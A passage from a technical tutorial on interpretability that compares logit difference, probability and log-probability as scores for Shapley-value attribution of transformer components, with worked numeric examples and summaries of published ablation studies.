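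Direct logit attribution also omits indirect effects. A head that supplies information to a later head may have an $a_i$ near zero even if the model fails without it. *Circuit Fingerprints* projects outputs onto a direction that separates two answers. This gives component scores that sum exactly, but the method ignores layer normalisation and indirect effects from earlier positions in the prompt. A Shapley calculation based on real ablations includes these effects, so its coalition scores are not exactly additive.

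### The case for the metric and its known flaws

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference is a natural unit for transformers. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so it can easily shift the logit difference by 1 but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5, or raise a probability by 0.20 whatever the starting point. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the milk sentence, this component adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of which other components are present.

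Their other two reasons are that a well-chosen foil controls for effects the researcher does not want to measure, such as a general preference for names, and that the metric is continuous, so it registers contributions too small to change the answer. For example, Makelov and colleagues found that patching a single direction inside one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average but made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts. However, they show that this patch works by activating a normally dormant pathway, so a large effect on the logit difference does not prove that the model ordinarily relies on the patched part.

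The metric has two main flaws in Heimersheim and Nanda's account. First, it rises both when the correct token's logit goes up and when the foil's goes down. They advise checking the two tokens separately, which is easy to do for Shapley values. By linearity, a component's credit for the logit difference is its credit for $z_w$ minus its credit for $z_o$, and the same runs provide both. (Subtracting the mean logit from each logit first gives them a fixed baseline.)

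The second flaw is more serious when the substitutes come from a corrupted prompt. On that prompt, the model usually gives the foil a higher logit than the correct answer, perhaps with a logit difference of −4. A patch that breaks the model pushes all the logits closer together, which might raise the difference to 0. The patched component then appears to contribute 4 logits in favour of the correct answer, although it has only disrupted the wrong answer.

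Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and, when these disagree, trust the logit difference most. They acknowledge that their argument about units fails if a component's output depends on the existing logit difference.

### The final normalisation ties the components together

The divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, so it changes with the coalition. Suppose head A adds 4 to the numerator of the logit difference, while head B adds nothing to it but raises $\sigma$ from 2 to 2.5 by writing a large vector in an unrelated direction. For simplicity, we set $\beta$ to zero and ignore A's effect on $\sigma$.

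| Heads left intact | Numerator | $\sigma$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A only | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B only | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Direct logit attribution gives A 1.6 and B 0. The Shapley values are 1.8 for A and −0.4 for B, because B shrinks the other components' contributions to the logit difference. B lowers the logit difference by 0.2 when A is absent and by 0.6 when A is present.

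Some real neurons work much like B. Baroni and colleagues study "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally, so they barely change any logit difference directly and act mainly by changing $\sigma$. Replacing each of the top three with its mean output changed the model's loss, but had no effect in a version the researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

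Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of the effect for a component with nothing downstream of it. If ablation changes the divisor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and the component's direct contribution by $\Delta a$, the score $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta a.$$

They write this for a single logit, but it also holds for a logit difference, apart from the constant $\beta$. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so $\sigma/\sigma'$ exceeds 1 and the remaining components' contributions to the logit difference grow. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output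 on other text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

The first term is proportional to the score, so normalisation has a larger effect on a single large logit than on a modest logit difference. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.3 and a logit difference of 3.5 gains 0.07. This may help explain why published estimates differ so much.

Two of the larger estimates of normalisation's effect use the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda find that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the exact effect of subtracting a head's output just before the final normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect in GPT-2 Small and zero in the version without normalisation.

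Studies that use logit difference as the score report smaller effects from normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated attention heads in GPT-2 XL, whose logit difference on the name task is normally about 4.5. Normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage when more than about 140 heads were ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to normalisation. These studies also used different models and tasks from the earlier ones, so the choice of score probably explains only part of the difference.

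Makelov and colleagues note that normalisation scales vary little across ordinary inputs. We cannot rely on this in a Shapley calculation, because many coalitions leave at least half the model ablated, and the resulting residual streams may never occur in normal use.

The rest of the model would still be nonlinear without the normalisation. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient by assuming that the model responds linearly. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without layer normalisation, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of its errors.

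### Later components respond to earlier ones

Ablating a component can also change what later components contribute. In the name task, "retrieval heads" attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Later "copy-suppression heads" attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Suppose a retrieval head adds 3 logits, and a suppression head subtracts 1 only when the retrieval head is present. The four coalitions score 0 (neither), 3 (retrieval only), 0 (suppression only) and 2 (both), so the interaction is −1.

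| Head | Direct logit attribution | Drop in score when ablated alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Suppression | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Direct logit attribution assigns the whole lost logit to the suppression head. The Shapley value splits it equally between the suppression head and the retrieval head that triggers it. Each method's scores sum to 2. The drops from ablating each head alone sum to only 1, because each drop includes the negative interaction between the heads, so it is subtracted twice.

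Gupta and colleagues measure such responses with an exact account in logits:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

The deficit $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and the harm $H$ is the fall in the model's logit difference. The gap between them has three parts: $R$ from weaker copy suppression, $B$ from all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ from the final normalisation. When the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, these responses restored 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from $R$, 0.51 from $B$ and 0.14 from $N$.

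The amount of compensation varies greatly between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, ending slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Components with the same direct contribution can therefore have very different marginal contributions in two models, even on a metric that is nearly linear in the residual stream.

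To check that specific heads cause the recovery, they removed about 0.8 logits and held selected backup and suppression heads at their ordinary outputs. The harm in the smallest model rose from −0.07 to 0.73 logits, close to the full deficit. In the largest model it rose from 0.58 to 1.02, more than the deficit of 0.85. Larger models therefore still contain heads that limit the damage, although these models compensate less in total.

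"Backup" suggests components that wait for a failure, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the compensation they observe is opposition that already exists in the intact model. They tested four models on judging statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry about half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of these core neurons' true-or-false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution of individual neurons and other small units downstream. For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution followed a line:

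$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

In 52 of them the slope $\gamma$ was negative, so the unit pulled against the core more strongly when the core's signal was stronger. (Ahmad and colleagues had selected units that write words related to truth or falsity, so this proportion may not hold for other units.)

The slope $\gamma$ is also the interaction between the core and the downstream unit when an ablation takes the core's signal from 1 to 0, because the downstream unit's contribution then changes from $\text{own} + \gamma$ to $\text{own}$. Zero, mean and resampled substitutes generally set the signal to different values of $\lambda$, so they produce interactions of different sizes in the same model.

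### One token against one foil

A logit difference involves only two tokens, even when it is perfectly additive. Suppose the milk sentence has three plausible next tokens, and three components add fixed amounts to their logits.

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ablated | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| P adds | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Q adds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R adds | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All three intact | 7 | 5 | 9 |

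With "John" as the foil, the logit difference rises from 0 to 2 and Q gets all the credit. P gets none because it raises both names' logits equally. R also gets none, although it keeps "the" ahead of "Mary" and so makes the model output the wrong answer. These credits correctly describe how the model chooses between the two names, but they would be misleading as an account of why it does or doesn't output "Mary".

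The logit difference also has no upper limit. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, increasing the logit difference from −3 to 3 raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.047 to 0.953. Increasing it from 6 to 12 raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.99999, but receives the same credit. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) find in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that logit differences between multiple-choice options keep growing during training. A later version of a model can therefore have a larger efficiency sum than an earlier one without answering any more questions correctly.

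### Other comparisons

Changing the foil changes the credits. The table below scores P, Q and R in four ways.

| Score for "Mary" | P | Q | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against "John" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Against "the" | 3 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| Against the average of both logits | 1.5 | 2 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Log-odds against all other tokens | 2.40 | 2 | −4.29 | 0.11 |

Each credit in the third row is the average of the two above it, because Shapley values are linear in the score. Ahmad and colleagues also use an averaged score, subtracting the mean logit of several contrasting tokens from the mean logit of several correct ones. This makes the result less dependent on any one token, but the average can hide a single contrasting token with a high logit.

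Wiegreffe and colleagues plot the gap between the predicted answer and the next-best option, along with the highest score among all other tokens, which shows whether a token outside the list of options scores highest. In a Shapley calculation, the researcher should choose the next-best option once and keep it for every coalition. Choosing it again for each coalition would subtract a maximum, whose slope changes whenever a different option becomes the highest, and so would create interactions between additive components.

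The log-odds in the last row compare the correct token with the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} = z_w - \ln\sum_{k \ne w} e^{z_k}.$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this score in *Forbidden Facts* to study how Llama-2 chat models avoid a correct answer that the prompt forbids. They chose it because it stays sensitive when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the other logits stay fixed, raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to its logit. This also raises the log-odds by 9.22, but it raises the probability by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01.

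They prove that raising the correct token's logit by $c$, with all others fixed, always raises its log-odds by exactly $c$. In the example, Q therefore adds 2 to the log-odds of every coalition. This result does not cover components that change other tokens' logits. P adds 1.81 to the log-odds when R is absent and 2.98 when R is present, because P also raises the logit of "John", which is a serious competitor only when R is not there to boost "the". P and R therefore have an interaction of 1.17 in log-odds, although their effects on the logits are additive.

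In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues also compared the sum of the effects of patching single components with the effect of patching them together, without letting later components respond to the patches. The two were nearly equal for small groups, but patching a large group together had a larger effect than the sum. The final normalisation and the curve in the log-odds could each produce this gap, and the experiment does not separate them.

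One can also attribute the whole distribution instead of choosing a foil. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues do this for classifiers in *Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions*, with input features as the players. Their Shapley composition gives each player a distribution over the classes instead of a number. To combine two credits, one multiplies them class by class and rescales the result to sum to 1. Combining the base prediction with all the credits in this way gives the model's prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency under these operations.

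For a language model, the calculation is simpler than it sounds. We can express each probability as a log-ratio to the geometric mean of all the probabilities. The softmax normaliser cancels again, leaving each token's logit minus the average logit:

$$\ln p_w - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k \ln p_k = z_w - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k z_k,$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens. The Shapley composition is equivalent to an ordinary Shapley value for each of these centred logits. In the example, P receives (1, 1, −2) for "Mary", "John" and "the". Subtracting entries recovers its credit against any foil, which is 1 − 1 = 0 against "John" and 1 − (−2) = 3 against "the". A researcher can therefore compute the credits first and choose the foil later.

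However, every component now has tens of thousands of credits, which someone has to summarise. The overall size of a composition is a poor summary, because it gives equal weight to every token, including those with almost no chance of being chosen. The method also does not remove the interactions from normalisation and compensation.

### Dividing by the gap

Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

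$$\hat u(S) = \frac{u(S) - u_{\text{corrupted}}}{u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Rescaling the logit difference with the same two reference values for every prompt, such as dataset averages, is an affine change, so the components keep their order and their shares of the total credit. The credits sum to 1 if the fully ablated model reproduces the corrupted score.

Dividing each prompt's contributions by its own gap changes the weights in the average, so a prompt with a gap of 0.1 counts forty times as much per logit as one with a gap of 4. Small gaps are especially a problem when large contributions cancel, as in the second prompt here.

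| | Credit for A | Credit for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | −1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Average in logits | 0.55 | 1.5 | 2.05 |
| Average credit divided by average gap | 0.27 | 0.73 | |
| Average of each prompt's fractions | −9.1 | 10.1 | |

The last two rows each sum to 1, but only the second-to-last resembles the credits in logits. In the last row, prompt 2 contributes fractions of −19 and 20, which far outweigh those from prompt 1. If A's credit on prompt 2 were −2.1 instead of −1.9, the gap would be −0.1 and the fractions would become 21 and −20.

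Makelov and colleagues divide prompt by prompt, using the clean logit difference as the denominator. It averages 3.5 and is positive on more than 99% of their prompts, so few fractions have the wrong sign, but some denominators could still be close to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that dividing self-repair by a head's direct effect often gave extreme, uninterpretable values, so they capped the fractions for normalisation between 0 and 100%. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the repair and the deficit over all prompts before dividing one by the other.

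## Probability as the score

Probability always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no rescaling. The softmax fits an unlimited range of logits into that interval by compressing both ends, so the same change in logits moves the probability by fewer percentage points near 0 or 1 than near the middle.

### What two logits are worth

Suppose a component raises the correct token's logit slightly and leaves every other logit alone. The probability then rises at the rate

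$$\frac{\partial p_w}{\partial z_w} = p_w(1-p_w).$$

This slope is largest at a probability of 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and to about 0.01 at 0.01 and 0.99. The slope changes over a larger step, so the gain from adding 2 logits varies with the starting probability as follows.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
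|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 35.1 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 46.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 38.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Heimersheim and Nanda likewise point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by about 1 percentage point or about 40, depending on the baseline. They also plot several metrics for patches at successive layers of GPT-2 Medium, on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, and after layer 18 the probability is almost flat. A reader who saw only the probability might conclude that one or two layers account for nearly all of the effect.

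Most components change many logits at once. For small changes, the effect on the correct token is

$$dp_w = p_w\Big(dz_w - \sum_k p_k\,dz_k\Big),$$

which compares the change in its own logit with the average change across the vocabulary, weighted by probability. The factor $p_w$ in front means that a very improbable token barely moves in absolute terms.

### Which coalitions supply the credit

If a component always adds $w$ logits to the log-odds $u$ of the correct token, its marginal contribution in probability is

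$$\sigma(u+w)-\sigma(u) = \int_u^{u+w} p(1-p)\,dt, \qquad p = \sigma(t).$$

Adding the component changes the probability by $w$ times the average slope over the stretch of curve that the component crosses. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders, so most of the credit comes from coalitions that leave the probability near the middle of its range, where the curve is steepest.

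For example, suppose ten components each add 1 logit to a baseline of −5. Together they raise the probability from 0.007 to 0.993, and each receives a credit of 0.099. A component is equally likely to join at any of the ten positions, but it adds only 0.011 to the probability if it joins first or last, compared with 0.231 if it joins fifth or sixth. The four middle positions account for 77% of its credit.

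If the baseline is 0 instead, the first three positions supply 90% of the credit. Sampling schemes that skip small coalitions would then miss most of the credit.

The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over only 4.4 logits, the steep part of the curve. If the coalitions' logits are spread evenly over a range of 10, 44% of the coalitions fall in this band, compared with 11% for a range of 40. The total credit cannot exceed 1 with either range. If the components are equal and helpful and the range is centred on the steep part, a component that adds 1 logit gets a credit of about 0.1 when the range is 10 and 0.025 when it is 40. A researcher who ablates more of the model can therefore reduce a head's credit without changing what the head does.

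The curve bends upward below a probability of one half and downward above it. This is why the two additive components in the earlier example looked synergistic from a low baseline and redundant from a higher one.

### Single patches scored both ways

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of probability and logit difference. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, restored one component's activation from a clean prompt, and measured how much the score recovered. They corrupted prompts either by swapping key words for similar ones or by adding random noise to the words' embeddings.

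In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored MLP outputs five adjacent layers at a time, at every token of the prompt. They then summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
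|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the score is probability, the last subject token dominates, which fits an earlier hypothesis that models retrieve facts there. Its advantage is small under logit difference when subjects are swapped, and reverses when noise is used instead.

The upward bend of the curve could produce this pattern. Starting from log-odds of −5, a patch that adds 1 logit raises the probability by 1.1 percentage points, and one that adds 2 raises it by 4.1, so doubling the effect in logits multiplies the effect in probability by 3.6. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation, and part of the gap may come from tokens other than the foil, which affect only the probability.

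The other main experiment used the name task in GPT-2 Small, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and head) lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time, averaged the effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With swapped names, they detected both heads using logit difference but missed 11.10 using probability.

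The corrupted prompts left the correct name with an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, almost three quarters of its value, but the threshold for detection was a fall of about 0.027. If we treat these averages as a single prompt, the head subtracts about 1.3 logits. The same subtraction would lower a probability of 0.5 by 29 percentage points.

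Noise left the correct name's probability at 0.13, which gave it more room to fall, and both harmful heads were detectable in probability. Zhang and Nanda then tried a stronger corruption, replacing all the names with three unrelated ones. The correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and neither harmful head was detectable in probability, although both were still detectable in logit difference.

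Probability also yielded fewer detections in two other tasks. With swapped words, Zhang and Nanda found five heads by logit difference and three by probability when GPT-2 Small had to complete a date range with a later year. When a four-layer model had to complete the documentation of a Python function, they tested each head separately at each token and made seven detections by logit difference and two by probability. In both tasks, logit difference also detected everything that probability did.

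Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability in general. In the swapped-name experiment, however, logit difference detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name into the prediction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that no combination of corruption method and metric recovers all the known heads on this task.

### Harmful components in a Shapley average

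All of these patches restore one head, or one window of MLP layers, in an otherwise corrupted run. Their effects resemble marginal contributions to the empty coalition, except that later components can respond to the patch. A Shapley value also includes coalitions in which other components have already raised the probability, so a harmful component can lower it further.

The floor still limits how negative its credit can be. A probability cannot fall below zero, so component $i$ can never take more from a coalition than the coalition already has:

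$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ge -v(S).$$

$\phi_i$ cannot be lower than minus the average probability before $i$ joins, taken over all orders. This holds for any model, whether or not its components are additive. The bound guarantees that a harmful component's credit is close to zero only if the probability is close to zero in nearly all the coalitions it joins.

This example shows the size of the effect. Ten components each add 1 logit, as before, and an eleventh subtracts 2. The last column gives the credit the eleventh would get if it added 2 logits instead.

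| Baseline | Probability with none and with all ten | Harmful component added to the ablated model | Its Shapley value | Shapley value if it added 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 and 0.5 | −0.00004 | −0.070 | +0.147 |
| −5 | 0.007 and 0.993 | −0.006 | −0.179 | +0.179 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.99995 | −0.381 | −0.147 | +0.070 |

From a baseline of −5, the harmful component lowers the probability by only 0.006 in the ablated model and by only 0.041 when all ten other components are present. Its Shapley value is −0.179 because it also joins intermediate coalitions on the steep part of the curve. Averaging over coalitions can therefore reveal a harmful component that single patches under those two conditions would miss.

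The problem partly remains in the first row, where the harmful component gets less than half as much credit, in absolute terms, as an equally strong helpful one. The ceiling has the opposite effect in the last row, where the helpful component gets less than half as much as the harmful one. Ranking components by absolute credit therefore understates harmful components on hard prompts and overstates them on easy ones. With a baseline of −15, all ten components together would raise the probability only to 0.007, and the harmful component's credit would shrink to −0.0008.

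Researchers can check this in small groups of heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 Small heads on the name task, using mean ablation. The ten heads come from five helpful classes, so the experiment would need to include heads 10.7 and 11.10 to show how much harm those two heads still do when probability is the score.

### Why deep layers gain the most probability

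A method that adds components in one fixed order doesn't average over orderings, so the metric can determine which layers look important. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) scored each neuron by how much adding its output to that of the layers below raised the correct token's probability or log-probability. They used the unembedding matrix to convert the residual stream directly into token probabilities, first just before the neuron's output joins it and then with that output added.

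Llama-7B's layers run from 0 to 31. For each of 3,141 factual questions, the ten MLP neurons with the highest probability gain were in layers 23 to 31, while the ten with the highest log-probability gain were in layers 17 to 31.

To explain the difference, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the model's initial vector to its final one. Log-probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps and then more slowly, while probability rose mostly in the last 20. A neuron in a middle layer can therefore multiply the answer's probability many times over but add very little to it, because the probability is still very low at that point.

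The effect is easy to reproduce with ten layers that each add exactly 1 logit, taking the log-odds from −8 to 2.

| Share of the total gain | First six layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 60% | 40% |
| Log-probability, in network order | 75% | 25% |
| Probability, in network order | 14% | 86% |
| Shapley value, either metric | 60% | 40% |

The layers contribute equally, so by symmetry they receive equal Shapley values under any metric. A Shapley calculation lets the last layer join first half as readily as it lets the first layer join last, so depth alone earns no credit. (This ignores the way later layers respond when earlier ones are ablated.)

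Yu and Ananiadou also zeroed the ten selected neurons and ran the model again. The correct token's average probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with the neurons chosen by log-probability gain, and to 10.0% with those chosen by probability gain. In GPT-2 Large, it fell from 7.1% to 3.4% and 3.7%, respectively. The choice of metric clearly affected which layers the neurons came from, but only slightly affected how far the probability fell when they were zeroed.

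Later evidence is limited. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) compared versions of the two scores in GPT-2 Large on ten hateful sentences. The correct last token's average probability was 0.100 after they disabled ten neurons chosen by log-probability, and 0.853 after they disabled ten chosen by probability gain. But they computed the log-probability score by ablating each neuron in the full model and the probability score from a formula, so the gap reflects more than the choice of metric. They also don't report which layers the neurons came from. *Back Attention* (2025) and *ACE* (2025) use Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score, *ACE* partly because the scores of separate vectors approximately add up.

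As a different kind of check, *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) converts the residual stream into a probability after each of several chosen layers and credits each chosen layer with the change since the previous one. The credits add up exactly to the total change, for the same reason that marginal contributions along any single order do. Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, answering "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The word "capital" gained 0.96 of its probability by layer 12, leaving almost nothing for later layers to add. The token "anoi", the second half of the city's name, gained 0.59 in the final layer.

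The deepest layers do not always get the most credit. Credit goes to the layers that move the token across the steep part of the curve, which are earlier for an easy token. The amounts also depend on which layers the researcher reads, because each layer read is also credited with the gains of any skipped layers just below it. One example sentence cannot show how common either pattern is.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, and finds that the word's probability emerges in late layers. The same caution applies here, because the word's log-odds may already have risen by a large amount in earlier layers.

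### Reasons to choose probability

The simplest reason to use probability as the score is that when a model samples its next token from the softmax probabilities, $p_w$ is the fraction of runs in which it produces the correct token. A credit of 0.2 then means that a component adds, on average over orders, 20 correct answers per 100 samples. Many systems divide the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax to make sampling more or less random. If so, the researcher should calculate $p_w$ at the same temperature.

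Extra logits for a nearly certain answer hardly change what users see, so from this point of view saturation is not an error. Nguyen argues that probability is usually the quantity people care about, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar case for reporting scientific findings in probability.

Scoring by probability also requires no foil. In the earlier example with components P, Q and R, using "John" as the foil hid R's effect entirely. Scoring the same eight coalitions by each token's probability gives these credits.

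| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.208 | 0.122 | −0.329 |
| Q | 0.225 | −0.066 | −0.159 |
| R | −0.422 | −0.146 | 0.568 |
| Sum | 0.011 | −0.091 | 0.080 |

Apart from rounding, each component's credits sum to zero across the tokens. This always holds because the probabilities sum to 1 in every coalition and a constant score gives every component zero credit. The table therefore shows how each component moves probability between tokens. Q moves probability to "Mary", mostly from "the" and a little from "John". R's large negative credit for "Mary" is visible because P and Q together raise that name's probability to 0.84 when R is absent.

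However, P gets almost as much credit for "Mary" as Q does, even though P raises both names equally. A researcher who wants to know how the model picks the right name still needs to compare that name with a foil.

Probabilities are also convenient when several answers are correct. If a sentence says that a war began in 1745, any later year is a plausible end, and the probability of a valid answer is the sum of the probabilities of all valid years. Shapley values are linear, so a component's credit for that sum is the sum of its credits for the individual years. Zhang and Nanda's logit version of the score adds the logits of all valid years and subtracts those of the invalid ones, so it gives a year the model would almost never produce the same weight as a likely one.

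Recent work on circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) uses probability in this way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference for tasks with one correct and one wrong token and a difference of probabilities for the rest. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports a difference of probabilities, because it always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues look at probabilities for a similar reason, since different models often have very different logit scales. But a component that pushes an answer down can become impossible to see after the softmax, so they use both probabilities and logits.

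If the score subtracts the foil's probability, a patch that merely breaks the model on a corrupted prompt can look like a recovery, as it can with the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda list the correct token's probability alone as free of this false positive. The subtraction also doesn't fix saturation. When the two tokens hold all the probability, the difference equals $2p_w - 1$, so every credit doubles and the shares stay the same.

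Converting probabilities back to log-odds does not always improve an explanation. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested the conversion on seven models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, with the input words as the players. When two redundant words support an answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay found that log-odds recovered such "either word is enough" rules more reliably when probabilities were near 0 or 1. But they did worse on rules that required both words, and they gave no consistent benefit on natural text.

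Longer answers reach the floor more easily, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give an answer a probability of 0.107. If an ablation halves each token's probability, the answer's probability falls to about 0.0001, and further damage barely changes the score. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity, removes this dependence on length.

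## Log-probability and loss as the score

Taking the logarithm of an answer's probability turns the product over its tokens into a sum. Flipping the sign and averaging over the tokens gives the loss. For a single token,

$$\ell = -\ln p_w = \ln\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_w,$$

which is the logarithm of the summed exponentiated logits minus the correct token's logit. To keep the credit of helpful components positive, we score coalitions by the log-probability, $-\ell$, so that credit is a number of nats saved.

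### Nearly straight when the model is wrong, flat when it is right

A small rise in the correct token's logit raises its log-probability at the rate $1-p_w$. A component that adds one logit therefore saves almost a whole nat while the correct token is improbable, and almost nothing once it is nearly certain. Adding 2 logits has these effects:

| Probability before | Probability after | Nats saved |
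|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 1.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The top and bottom rows show similarly small gains in probability, of 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, but the top row's gain in log-probability is over 200 times as large as the bottom row's.

If only two tokens are possible, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the logit difference. The loss is roughly linear, close to $-u$, when $u is well below zero, and close to 0 when $u$ is well above zero. The log-probability curve flattens as $u$ rises, so two components that each add a fixed positive amount to $u$ always look redundant. The table shows the log-probability interactions for the earlier example of two components that each add 2 logits, with their probability interactions for comparison.

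| Baseline | Credit for each, in nats | Interaction in log-probability | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0 |
| −4 | 1.66 | −0.46 | +0.28 |
| −8 | 1.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

With a baseline of $u = -4$, each component adds 2 logits regardless of the other, yet in the same four runs the two look redundant on log-probability and synergistic on probability. The apparent redundancy is largest when the components move the model from $u < 0$ to $u > 0$. It almost disappears when the model is wrong in all four runs, because log-probability then behaves like a logit difference.

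With more than two tokens, the rule still holds for components that raise only the correct token's logit, but it can fail for components that lower the logits of wrong tokens. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 0 and two wrong tokens have logits of 2 each. Component A lowers the first wrong token's logit by 5, and component B lowers the second's by 5. A alone reduces the loss by only 0.63 nats, because the other wrong token still has a higher logit than the correct one. When B is present, A reduces the loss by 2.04 nats. The interaction is +1.41, although A and B are additive in the logits.

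### No limit on how bad the score can get

A probability cannot fall below zero, which limits the blame a harmful component can receive on a hard prompt. Log-probability has no such floor. In the earlier example, ten components each added 1 logit and an eleventh either subtracted or added 2. In log-probability, the eleventh receives these credits:

| Baseline | If it subtracts 2 | If it adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
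| −10 | −1.91 | +1.69 |
| −5 | −1.18 | +0.82 |
| 0 | −0.31 | +0.09 |

The curve only flattens as the logit rises, so losing 2 logits always changes the score more than gaining 2 does. Ranking components by absolute credit therefore favours harmful ones at every baseline. On the easiest prompt, a harmful component gets more than three times as much absolute credit as a helpful one with the same size effect on the logit.

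Log-probability has no lower bound, which matters most for the empty coalition. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean loss of 3.25 nats for GPT-2 Medium on educational web pages. If the fully ablated model guessed uniformly, the credits would sum to about 7.6 nats. But an ablated model can be confidently wrong. If its mean loss were 20 nats, the credits would sum to about 16.8 nats, and 9.2 of those would only bring the model to the level of uniform guessing.

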